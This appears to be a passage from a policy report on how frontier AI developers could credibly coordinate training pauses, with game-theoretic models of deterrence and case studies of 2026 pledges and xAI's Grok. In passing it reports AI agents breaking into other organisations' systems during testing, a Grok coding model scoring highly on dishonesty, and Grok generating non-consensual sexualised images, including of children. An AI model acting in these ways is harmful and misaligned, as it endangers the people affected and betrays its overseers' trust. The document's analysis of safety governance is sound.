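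Google did much the same with Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful model. Defenders got it on 28 October and the public on 10 November, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). Defenders had the same 13-day head start with Argon.

The other two models listed in Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) are Hydrogen and Neon. Google reversed the order with Neon, beginning the general release immediately and promising defenders their own version "in the coming days", according to its *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Yet Google reports that Neon scored 90.5% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, while Newsbricks reports 88.2% for Carbon.

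Google says Neon's safeguards against misuse are comparable to Carbon's. It also advertises that Neon refuses far less legitimate work, so Google is competing on the same point as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2.

These releases show what a developer risks by pausing, but Google would probably have released strong models that autumn even if its rivals hadn't paused. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Gemini 4 improved largely because of investments and decisions DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier. That was around May, well before OpenAI announced its first training pause. The pauses may still have made Google's models look stronger by comparison.

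### What customers and investors can tell us

There is little solid evidence that customers left the companies that paused. In Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said Neon had attracted the most daily users on Google's coding platform and in its Gemini app, but he gave no user numbers or market shares. He also said people were willing to change platforms when they found something that worked better. If he is right, a company that falls behind can lose customers quickly, but it can also win them back with its next model.

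Even exact market shares wouldn't isolate the effect of a pause. Google launched Argon at an introductory price that it planned to double. If Argon kept using the same number of tokens, the units of text customers pay for, its cost per task would rise from 60% of GPT-6 Astra's to about 120%. A customer who left OpenAI in October may therefore have left for the discount rather than because of GPT-6.1 Astra.

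Lost revenue is also hard to measure, because a company can't observe what it would have earned without a delay. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to its competitors. Both statements make it plausible that restraint is expensive, but Amodei has an interest in showing that Anthropic makes sacrifices, and a prospectus has to warn of risks that may never materialize.

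Share prices may give an early indication of the cost. Anthropic's shares were up about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, which Tech Trenches took as a sign that the market didn't see six weeks as a cost. They closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to WPXI.

Anthropic's shares could have risen for other reasons even if investors thought the delay was a mistake. As the blog points out, MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month, so they may already have allowed for its cost.

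Falls in market value are no easier to interpret. Anthropic reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day of trading, then settled at around $1.3 trillion during a general sell-off of AI shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about half a trillion dollars in value in one day that autumn because investors worried about its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026. If Google had announced a training pause that morning, many people would have blamed the pause for the fall.

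### Whether any pause led a rival to pause

Anthropic's summer pause is the most obvious candidate for a pause prompted by a rival's, because the company disclosed it two weeks after OpenAI announced its own. But Anthropic may have decided to pause first. Both companies had also discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so each may have paused for that reason without copying the other.

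OpenAI's second training pause may also have influenced Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining. Anthropic described the decision as recent in its late-October prospectus, about a month after the pause. The timing fits, but Anthropic said it was delaying to protect its weights and improve alignment, not to follow OpenAI.

That delay could now provide a better test. No incident at Anthropic caused it, so if a rival postponed its own training and cited Anthropic's example as a reason, that would be good evidence that restraint can spread. The first reactions showed little sign of this. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but Tech Trenches points out that they named no threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Google moved further from Anthropic's position. In the interview published at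 almost the same time, Kavukcuoglu credited recursive self-improvement for his company's faster releases, although he said that human oversight would remain essential.

Developers seem more willing to copy limits on who gets a model first than to copy a training pause. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5's cyber capability in this way, and Google later gave defenders early access to Argon and Carbon. Both companies may have had their own reasons, but such limits are easier to adopt than a pause because a company can keep working on its next model and start earning money from the current one. If A wants others to follow its example, giving defenders a head start will probably work better than stopping a training run. But developers can easily drop this practice too, as Google's release of Neon showed.

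## Making a joint promise that rivals can believe

When Anthropic and OpenAI paused training in 2026, each decided alone when to stop and restart, and neither pause committed the other company to anything. A would probably accept a longer delay if it knew that B, C and D would delay too, but it needs a promise specific enough that everyone would notice a breach.

### What the promise has to specify

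Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay published in June 2026, lists much of what a credible pause needs. Developers have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and each must be able to verify that the others have stopped. They also have to agree on what stopping means. For the five developers in the example, the terms might be:

1. Trigger: two independent testers find that a model can break into a well-defended network without human help.
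2. Duty: every signatory stops training and selling models that do as well on the same test.
3. Verification: inspectors at each company check every week what its chips are being used for.
4. Adjudicator: a panel that no signatory employs decides within a week whether a disputed model is covered.
5. End: a developer may resume when the panel finds that its safeguards pass an agreed test, and the whole pause lapses after 90 days unless the signatories renew it.

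A promise that lacks one of these is easy to evade. Without a trigger, B can say that the time hasn't come. If the duty is vague, B can stop one training run and move its chips to another. Without verification, A may not learn that B carried on until B releases its next model. Without an adjudicator, the two companies will argue about whether B's model counts while B keeps training it. And a company that doesn't know when a pause will end has good reason not to join.

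Verification may be the hardest part to arrange. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, that its inputs have many other uses, and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can build an inspection system, but adds that such systems took decades. The technology analyst Rob Enderle, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), also thinks scattered computing resources and private data centres are far harder to track than nuclear facilities.

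Inspections would also have to be frequent. The leading models are so close in capability that a company inspected every three months could gain a significant lead between visits.

### Pausing when any developer finds a danger

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Felstead summarises its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
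2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure. They also stop work on similar models and withhold related research.
4. During the pause, people analyse the dangerous capability and put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

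Suppose E's model fails a test for cyberattack capability. A, B, C and D have equally capable models, so they have to stop as well. But their models already refuse dangerous requests, and the four developers already monitor misuse and vet customers before giving them full access. If those safeguards meet the thresholds, the four can resume quickly while E is still building its own. The scheme would therefore put the most pressure on the developer that took the fewest precautions, even though the trigger is a dangerous capability rather than a lack of safeguards.

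It would also give developers less reason to avoid honest testing. A developer that finds a problem and pauses alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, so it has a reason not to look very hard for problems. If its rivals have to pause too, it loses less by looking. However, a developer whose models are still too weak to count as similar can keep working and catch up, so much depends on how the developers define "similar".

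False alarms would be disruptive because each one stops several companies. Suppose five developers submit 30 new models a year, 27 of which lack the dangerous capability, and the test wrongly flags 10% of those 27. The industry could then expect two or three needless pauses a year. If each took four weeks to clear up, about as long as the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, work on the affected models would stop for nearly 11 weeks a year. Requiring an equally accurate, independent second test to confirm each alarm would reduce this to about one needless pause every four years, but would also miss more of the models that have the capability.

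Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in how firmly they bind the developers:

| Version | What a developer commits to | Who could hold it to this |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though it faces public pressure to pause | The public |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other developers to commission outside tests, report failures and pause | The other developers |
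| Mutual auditor | Its own contract with a shared auditor, to pause if the auditor reports a failure at any developer | The auditor |
| Pausing requirements | Obeying a law | The government |

The pauses of 2026 were voluntary, so they gave rivals little to rely on. An agreement to pause would give them much more to rely on, but it would carry a considerable antitrust risk.

A shared auditor could also tell B to pause without revealing which developer's model had failed or how capable that model was. This secrecy could help because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team may cut safety when it learns that a rival is close. B would still learn from the order that somebody had built something dangerous. METR, which works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, is the closest thing to a shared auditor so far, but its job is to assess each company, not to stop one because of what it finds at the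 other.

### Promises that wait for other promises

Anthropic also wrote in its June essay that, if systems existed to verify a slowdown, it would "expect" to slow or pause its own work, provided that the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

This promise is weak because "expect" makes it a prediction about Anthropic's behaviour, and the prediction applies only once somebody has built a verification system that doesn't yet exist. The essay says that several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop, but it doesn't say which ones. It does commit Anthropic's research institute to helping build the verification systems, which Anthropic can do whatever its rivals decide.

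The following week, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called instead for an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, including slowing frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In a later proposal for federal rules, OpenAI argued that decisions about the pace of AI should be made through democratic processes, not by any one lab or company. There is a good case for this, since the public bears much of the risk, but it also lets OpenAI favour a slowdown without having to slow down before governments act.

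Some observers doubted Anthropic's motives. Enderle called the essay strategic marketing that hyped the company's capabilities to investors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing days earlier. These suspicions are hard to settle because the pledge required no sacrifice from Anthropic in June, so either a sincere or a cynical company could have made it. Rivals wouldn't need to know Anthropic's motives if they could check its conduct, but the pledge gave them no conduct to check.

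Conditional pledges can also fail when everyone is sincere. Suppose developer A promises to pause if developer B does, and B promises to pause if A does. Both keep their word if they both pause, but they also keep it if neither does, because neither condition has been met. They could carry on for years while each waits for the other.

One solution is for both developers to sign the same document with a start date. Another is for A to make a small first move, such as a two-week pause that it extends only if B joins. A then risks losing two weeks instead of several months, and B can see that A meant what it said.

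### How many rivals are enough

A pledge that depends on every rival complying will often fail, even when each one is very likely to comply. Suppose company A promises to pause only if B, C, D and E all do, and each independently has a 90% chance of complying. The chance that all four comply is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With nine rivals, it is 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

A threshold pledge takes effect when enough rivals comply, even if some don't. It is much more likely to start:

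| Number of rivals | All must comply | All but one | All but two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 95% | More than 99% |
| 9 | 39% | 77% | 95% |

The advantage remains when rivals are less reliable. If each of four rivals has only a 70% chance of complying, there is a 24% chance that all four comply but a 65% chance that at least three do.

In return, A has to accept that it may pause while a rival continues. With four rivals at 90% and a threshold of three, one rival will continue in about 31% of the cases in which the pledge takes effect. Whether A can accept that depends on which rival continues, because a developer six months behind can do less damage to A's position than the current leader can. The threshold could therefore require three rivals including the leader, or enough rivals to control a certain share of the industry's computing power.

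A threshold also tempts each rival to let the others pause without it. If three of A's four rivals are enough, B may hope that the other three will comply, so that it can get ahead while they pause. A unanimous pledge avoids this because B knows that its refusal will end the pause. The developers could reduce the temptation by setting a short first pause and requiring everyone to join before they extend it.

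The percentages assume that each company decides independently, but the companies read the same news and face many of the same investors and governments. If all four always made the same choice, the chance that everyone complies would be 90%, and a threshold would add nothing. A threshold helps most when one company has reasons to refuse that the others don't share. For example, if E has already said it will never pause, a pledge that needs all four has no chance.

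### Developers that won't join

Chinese developers are among the most likely to hold out, since they would have to trust an arrangement designed largely by their American competitors. In an essay on US and Chinese leadership in AI, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying the technology and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A Chinese company reading this might reasonably suspect that a joint pause was meant to preserve the American lead.

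American developers could still slow down for a limited time even if China did not. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. If American companies worked at half speed for six months while Chinese companies kept their usual pace, that lead would shrink to four months. A complete stop for six months would shrink it to one. At its narrowest, the gap has been four months. Starting from there, six months at half speed would leave a one-month lead, and a complete stop would put the Americans two months behind.

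These figures assume that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. But some developers improve their models by distillation, which means training them on another model's output. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. If followers learn a lot from the leaders' new models, a pause by the leaders will slow the followers too, and the lead will last longer than calculated.

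A pause among American companies could, for example, end if a developer outside the agreement came within two months of the leader on an index everyone had chosen beforehand. This exit would make the pause safer to join, although the index might miss a strong model that a Chinese company was using only internally.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a duty to stop selling a dangerous one would come too late. The testing has to happen before the developer releases the weights. The signatories would also have to decide whether any of them may release weights during a pause.

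American companies disagreed about openness in the same month that their employees called for the means to slow down. As the blogger Simon Willison recounts, Anthropic did not sign a letter supporting open-weight models. Three days later it published its own position, warning of misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks but saying it had never advocated a ban. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the call for pacing came only days after the same labs had championed openness. Openness and pacing are compatible if developers release older or weaker models openly, but they conflict if a developer wants to publish the model that triggered a pause.

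### Making victory less valuable

Developers could also make breaking a promise less tempting by reducing what the winner gains. A windfall clause commits a company to share its profits if they become extremely large. Bova and colleagues added such a clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with one winner.

Take the example from that model in which the leader is 0.2 ahead and each of two companies values its rival's success half as much as its own. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, because the runner-up would overtake it if it were any more careful. Now suppose both have promised that the winner will give up part of a prize worth 1:

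| What the winner gives up | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A tenth, to the runner-up | 0.60 | 40% | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| A fifth, to charity | 0.53 | 47% | 0.43 | 0.27 |

If the winner gives a tenth to the runner-up, winning is worth 0.9 and losing to a successful rival is worth 0.6. The runner-up then has less reason to gamble on overtaking, so the leader can be more careful. Both companies expect to do better, because the lower risk of disaster is worth more to them than the money the winner gives away. This is true even if the money goes to a charity that neither company cares about.

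The developers should sign such a clause early, while several of them still think they might lose, because a company certain of winning would be giving money away for nothing. The clause also has to hold after one of them wins, when the winner may be rich enough to fight any lawsuit or may have spent its profits on expansion so that they never reach the agreed level.

A windfall clause only affects companies that are racing for money. If A fears that E would misuse a powerful AI, a share of E's profits won't reassure A. The clause would also do little about E's unsafe cyber model, because E is selling it now for ordinary revenue. A windfall clause is better suited to a race in which one company might end up with most of an enormous market.

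### The promises of 2026

Employees, a chief executive and the White House all put their names to documents about frontier safety between July and September 2026. They compare as follows:

| | "Pacing the Frontier" letter, 28 July | Amodei's three-step plan, 12 September | White House Accord, 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None | None; Amodei thinks the need has already arisen | None |
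| Duty | The US government should support work on tools for pacing | Common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, still to be negotiated | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Verification | Part of the work still to be done | Embedded evaluators | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company |
| Adjudicator | None | None named in the summary of the plan | A committee of each company's own board |
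| End | None | No date; evaluators confirm that companies have taken adequate time over safety | None |

The letter's signatories asked Washington to support work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development. They did not mean the letter as a promise. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they called for neither a stop nor a pause, and argued that no single company or country could slow things down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, and Willison later counted 1,324.

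Employees can't bind their employers, but thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The letter also gives each company some evidence about the others. If many of a company's senior researchers have publicly asked for a way to slow down, the company may find it harder to break a pause in secret, because it would need some of them to do the work.

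Amodei's plan goes further because it asks companies to change what they do. It has three steps, though he doesn't insist on their order. The first is embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted on its own. In the second, companies in democratic countries would set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked AI progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

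He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI. He thinks current models are much more informative, and that even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A rival that accepts this argument has its own reason to want a pause, which would bring the situation closer to an assurance game.

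The second step is the one that would bind rivals to each other, but the summary of the plan gives no figure for how fast is too fast, so the endorsements that followed are hard to interpret. The chair of Google DeepMind was among those who supported a slower pace within hours, and Google released four Gemini 4 models that autumn. Nobody can say whether Google broke its word, because the endorsement set no limit. Altman's promise to match the evaluators was more specific, so critics could compare it with what OpenAI delivered in November.

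Amodei has since announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research. This is more precise, with a clear trigger, duty and end. If B and C adopted the same wait, and the same outside team checked all three companies, they would have a modest joint promise that met most of the five requirements. They would still need someone to decide which research counts as safety work and is exempt.

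The White House Accord has the most formal backing of the three. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack into systems;
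2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
4. put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the work and receiving the reports.

The four layers cover only a company's own conduct. According to the text, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and no layer specifies what A should do if E releases an unsafe system. A company that finds a problem must fix it, but the accord sets no deadline and doesn't require the company to stop training or selling the model in the meantime.

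The outside audit is also narrow. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If A intends to block 95% of attempts at misuse and E intends to block 10%, both could pass by meeting their own targets. The word "robust" in the first layer might rule out E's controls, but the accord doesn't define it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to show them to its rivals or the public.

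The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it only morally binding. It still has some value to a rival because it commits companies with weaker reputations for safety, such as Meta and xAI, to the same kind of outside audit as Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that never appoints an auditor will also have plainly broken a commitment that its chief executive or president signed. No Chinese developer took part.

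The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. They could use those meetings to define "robust", choose a common test and decide what a company must do when its model fails. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

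## Punishing a developer that breaks ranks

A joint promise is easier to believe if breaking it carries a heavy penalty. The White House Accord is voluntary, so a signatory that breaks it faces a penalty only if its rivals, its business partners or a government impose one. The simplest threat A can make is to be careless if E is, which A can do without anyone's help.

### How much patience the threat requires

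Suppose A and E compete over many rounds. A stays safe as long as E does, but if E is ever unsafe, A will be unsafe in every later round. Whether this keeps E safe depends on four quantities:

- T, the temptation, is what E earns in a round by being unsafe while A is safe.
- R, the reward, is what each earns in a round when both are safe.
- P, the punishment, is what each earns in a round when both are unsafe.
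- δ, the discount factor, is how much E values next round's earnings compared with this round's. At 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now.

If E stays safe, it earns R in every round, which is worth R / (1 − δ) in total. If E is unsafe now, it earns T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP / (1 − δ). Staying safe is at least as good if

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

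δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The top of the fraction is E's immediate gain from defecting. The bottom is that gain plus R − P, the amount E loses in each later round. The bigger the gain compared with the loss, the more E has to care about the future.

In the market that Han and colleagues model, suppose an unsafe developer has a 55% chance of a disaster in which it loses the round's earnings but stays in business. Then T = 1.08, R = 1 and P = 0.9, so δ has to be at least 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. E will stay safe even if it values next round's earnings half as much as this round's.

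The race might also end before A can retaliate. If each round has a probability q of being the last, E should multiply its discount factor by 1 − q. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation fails once q exceeds about 51%, because 0.9 × 0.49 is about 0.44, the lowest value that sustains cooperation. At that probability, the race lasts about two rounds on average.

E also has reason to believe the threat, because once E is unsafe, A earns 0.9 by being unsafe too and 0.6 by staying safe.

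These results look encouraging, but they change quickly with the danger:

| Chance that an unsafe developer loses the round's earnings | Smallest discount factor that keeps E safe | Highest chance of a last round, if E discounts at 0.9 | Rounds of retaliation needed, if E discounts at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.90 | 0.2% | 37 |
| 53% | 0.68 | 24% | 3 |
| 55% | 0.44 | 51% | 1 |
| 57% | 0.19 | 79% | 1 |

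The last column is for a race with no known end, where retaliation often needn't be permanent to deter defection. At 55%, E gains 0.08 by defecting and then loses 0.1 in a single round of retaliation. Discounted to the time of defection, that loss is 0.09, which is more than the gain.

Below 50%, both companies do best when both are reckless. A's retaliation would therefore benefit E, so threatening to retaliate can't deter E, however patient the companies are. E's cyber model may well fall in this range.

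Another drawback of the threat is that A carries it out by making an unsafe release of its own. A penalty that hurts E while A stays safe would avoid this, and it could also work below 50%. At 55%, a penalty of 0.08 a round, only about 7% of what E earns by defecting, would cancel E's gain. At 20%, the penalty would have to be 0.92, or nearly half of E's earnings. If A caught E only half the time, it would have to double the penalty, which at 20% would take almost everything E earned in that round.

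### Why deterrence can fail

Even in a long race, the chance of a decisive lead weakens the threat of retaliation. Suppose one unsafe round at the 55% level also gives E a 5% chance of a decisive lead, worth as much as 20 rounds of careful business. This adds 1 to the temptation, bringing it to 2.08. The discount factor E needs then rises from 0.44 to 0.92, so an E with a discount factor of 0.9 will now defect. Rivals may also be unable to punish E once it has a decisive lead, because it no longer needs anything they could withhold.

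Punishment also deters less when the race has few rounds, and a known last round is worse. If both companies know that the race has exactly ten rounds, neither can threaten to punish the other after the tenth, so both will act unsafely in it. Since they will do that whatever happens in the ninth round, neither has a reason to act safely in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real developers don't know when their race will end, so the threat of punishment can still deter them.

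False alarms make the threat of retaliation both weaker and more harmful. Suppose A and E test each other's releases, and each test wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Each round then has a 19% chance that at least one company retaliates against a safe release. If retaliation is permanent, cooperation will last about five rounds on average. The companies know this, so each has less to lose by cheating. Even if the tests catch every real violation, the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation at the 55% level rises from 0.44 to 0.55.

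Shorter retaliation limits the damage but does not eliminate it. With these false alarms and a discount factor of 0.9, one round of retaliation is no longer enough to deter cheating at the 55% level, but two rounds are. A and E would then be unsafe in more than a quarter of all rounds, even though neither ever cheated.

### Punishing only those who promised

A penalty could instead apply only to companies that agreed to it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add such promises to the short race with a large prize. Two developers can promise each other to be safe, and the promise holds only if both make it. A developer that breaks it may be punished by the other, but nobody may punish a developer that never promised. The simulated developers can follow five strategies:

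| Strategy | Promises to be safe? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Is safe if the other promises too, and punishes it for cheating; is unsafe if there is no agreement |
| Non-punisher | Yes | Does the same, but leaves punishment to others |
| Cheat | Yes | Is always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Is always unsafe |
| Independent safe developer | No | Is always safe |

Punishment slows both the developer being punished and the one punishing it. In the main simulations, it cuts a cheating developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. The punisher's speed falls from 1 to either 0.7 or zero, depending on how much punishing is assumed to slow it.

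Which strategy does best depends on the chance that an unsafe developer loses everything. Below 33%, developers that openly take risks dominate. Between 33% and 78%, where private and shared interests conflict, punishers dominate at first, but independent safe developers take over as the chance rises and remain dominant above 78%. Some cheats still survive when punishing them greatly reduces the punisher's own payoff.

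Han and colleagues compare this with a system in which safe developers may punish any unsafe developer, whether or not it made a promise. When punishing does little harm to the punisher, that system suppresses risk-taking even below 33%, which they call over-regulation. When it does a lot of harm to the punisher, much unsafe behaviour remains in the middle range. Promises improve both results, although the model again leaves out harm to people outside the race.

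The promises work partly because punishers also act unsafely when they meet a developer that hasn't promised, so an open risk-taker gains no advantage over them. This protects A from exploitation, but it is a poor response to E's release if E never made a promise. In that case, A cannot punish E in the model and copies it instead.

Developers that keep their own promise but don't punish cheats are a problem for any group that has to enforce its own rules. They benefit from other developers' punishments without sharing the burden of carrying them out. When nobody cheats, they do exactly as well as punishers, so nothing stops them from becoming common. There may then be few developers willing to punish one that cheats later.

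The same could happen among the five developers. Suppose cutting E off would cost whoever did it $10 million, and bringing E back into line would be worth $6 million to each of A, B, C and D. None of them would act alone, because any that did would lose $4 million. But if they shared the cost equally, each would pay $2.5 million and gain $3.5 million overall.

An outside institution could punish unsafe developers instead. In Han and colleagues' simulations, this works about as well as punishment by other developers, though a smaller penalty produces less safety in the middle range. But in the model, nobody pays for the institution, and it never mistakes a safe developer for an unsafe one.

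### The sanctions available in practice

Han and colleagues suggest that careful developers could slow a careless one by reporting it to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to share and collaborate with it. Some companies outside the race can also refuse to host or distribute its product. These sanctions differ a good deal in who bears the burden and in how the careless developer is likely to react.

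Criticizing E publicly carries little risk for A, unless E can easily respond by pointing to A's own record. The criticism does E some harm if customers, journalists or potential employees care about safety, and A can withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong. It probably won't make E race faster, but it could advertise E to customers who dislike safeguards.

Ending information sharing can easily hurt the wrong people. If A finds a new way to jailbreak chatbots and doesn't warn E, criminals may use it against E's customers or the public. E would probably stop warning A in return. Less contact could also make the companies more hostile to each other, and greater hostility increases the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A would do better to keep sending safety warnings and withhold help that mainly makes E's models more capable. It could also offer that help to careful developers as a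 reward. Han and colleagues find that rewards can encourage safety without the over-regulation that punishment may cause.

If A cuts E off from its models, A loses the revenue from E's staff. The effect on E depends on what it can use instead. Suppose A's coding model makes E's engineers 20% faster and B's makes them 17% faster. If only A cuts E off, E loses about 2.5% of its speed. If every rival cuts E off and E's own model makes its engineers 10% faster, E loses about 8%. Acting together hurts E more, but it may also be an illegal group boycott. Either way, E gains a reason to improve its own coding model, which could later help it develop AI faster.

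Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in 2025 in a dispute over terms of use rather than safety, but it still allowed access for safety evaluation. A developer that cuts off a rival for safety reasons should make the same exception. Otherwise it loses the rival's testers, who are highly motivated to find its mistakes.

Cloud hosts and app stores can do more damage by refusing to serve E, because E reaches its customers through them. The host or store gives up the fees E pays, and ordinary customers lose a product they may have used harmlessly. E could respond by building its own data centres or selling through its website, which would make the next refusal less effective. If the host or store also develops AI, E will suspect it of using safety as an excuse to remove a competitor.

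Complaining to a regulator costs developer A little at first because the public pays for the investigation, although the regulator may start scrutinizing A as well. E might rush a release before the regulator decides, but a later rule binding all five developers would reduce the pressure to race. Regulators can also impose much larger penalties than rivals can, but they usually take much longer to do so.

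Governments can make threats that companies can't, such as banning chip exports to each other or sabotaging a data centre. The same conditions apply, with higher stakes. A government that expects the first very powerful AI to settle everything has little reason to fear later retaliation, and a false alarm about a secret training run could start a conflict. Han and colleagues note that countries' sovereignty has made treaties on climate change, timber and fisheries difficult to monitor and enforce. Deterrence between states may still prevent some reckless projects, but a company can't count on it to restrain E.

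### Grok 4 arrives without a safety report

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, has faced several of these sanctions over its chatbot, Grok. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. As Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, points out, xAI had promised at an international summit in Seoul the year before to be transparent about its models' capabilities and risk assessments.

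Staff at xAI's rivals punished it with public criticism. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk*, Al-Sibai quotes another critic who had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but insisted that "it's not about competition". xAI's defenders could point out that Google and OpenAI had also released models before publishing their system cards.

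Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but, according to Nolan, didn't give the results.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, six weeks after the release. xAI (2025) put the same date on a risk management framework covering misuse and loss of control. The order of events suggests that criticism may have helped, though xAI could have been planning to publish anyway.

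The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that a week after publishing the framework, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that exceeded one of its limits. The model had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on a test for which the framework set a limit of 50%. xAI published the figure but didn't directly acknowledge the breach. It argued that the result wasn't a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant.

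xAI kept publishing, with xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November and a new framework at the end of December. In that framework, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with California's transparency law, so by then the company had a legal reason to publish as well as a reputation to repair. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also links the fuller frameworks from xAI and four other developers to approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU. It found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

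The documents didn't improve steadily, either. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, assessed misuse and loss of control and reported tests on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But SpaceXAI wrote that the main purpose of its Grok 4.5 card was to describe the model's capabilities. It also boasted that it never restricted legitimate uses or silently switched customers to a weaker model. A developer that sells its product this way may not mind disapproval from safety researchers at rival companies.

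Large cloud companies could have refused to sell Grok, but Microsoft and Google both offered it. On its *Grok 4* page, Microsoft warns customers that the model was less aligned than others it had evaluated and sold directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. This warning costs Microsoft much less than a refusal and may steer careful customers elsewhere, but it won't stop careless ones. By August 2026, Grok had been through a much bigger scandal than a missing report, yet Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* page shows that Google, a direct rival, began offering that model that month.

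### The image abuse of January 2026

Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button that let people on X, Elon Musk's social network, edit any image on the site. Some used it to undress people in photographs, including children, without their consent. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images the group examined showed people in "minimal attire", and about 2% of those people appeared to be 18 or younger. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse in total. She also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

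Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. In their letter, they argued that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claim that app stores are safer than direct downloads (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*).

Apple was already in a strong position to act, because it could reject each new version of an app until it was satisfied. Based on a letter Apple sent to the senators on 30 January, The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple found X and Grok had broken its rules and demanded a plan to moderate content. Apple rejected xAI's first update because the changes didn't go far enough. After another round, it accepted X's changes but rejected Grok's again and warned that it might remove the app. It eventually approved a later version of Grok.

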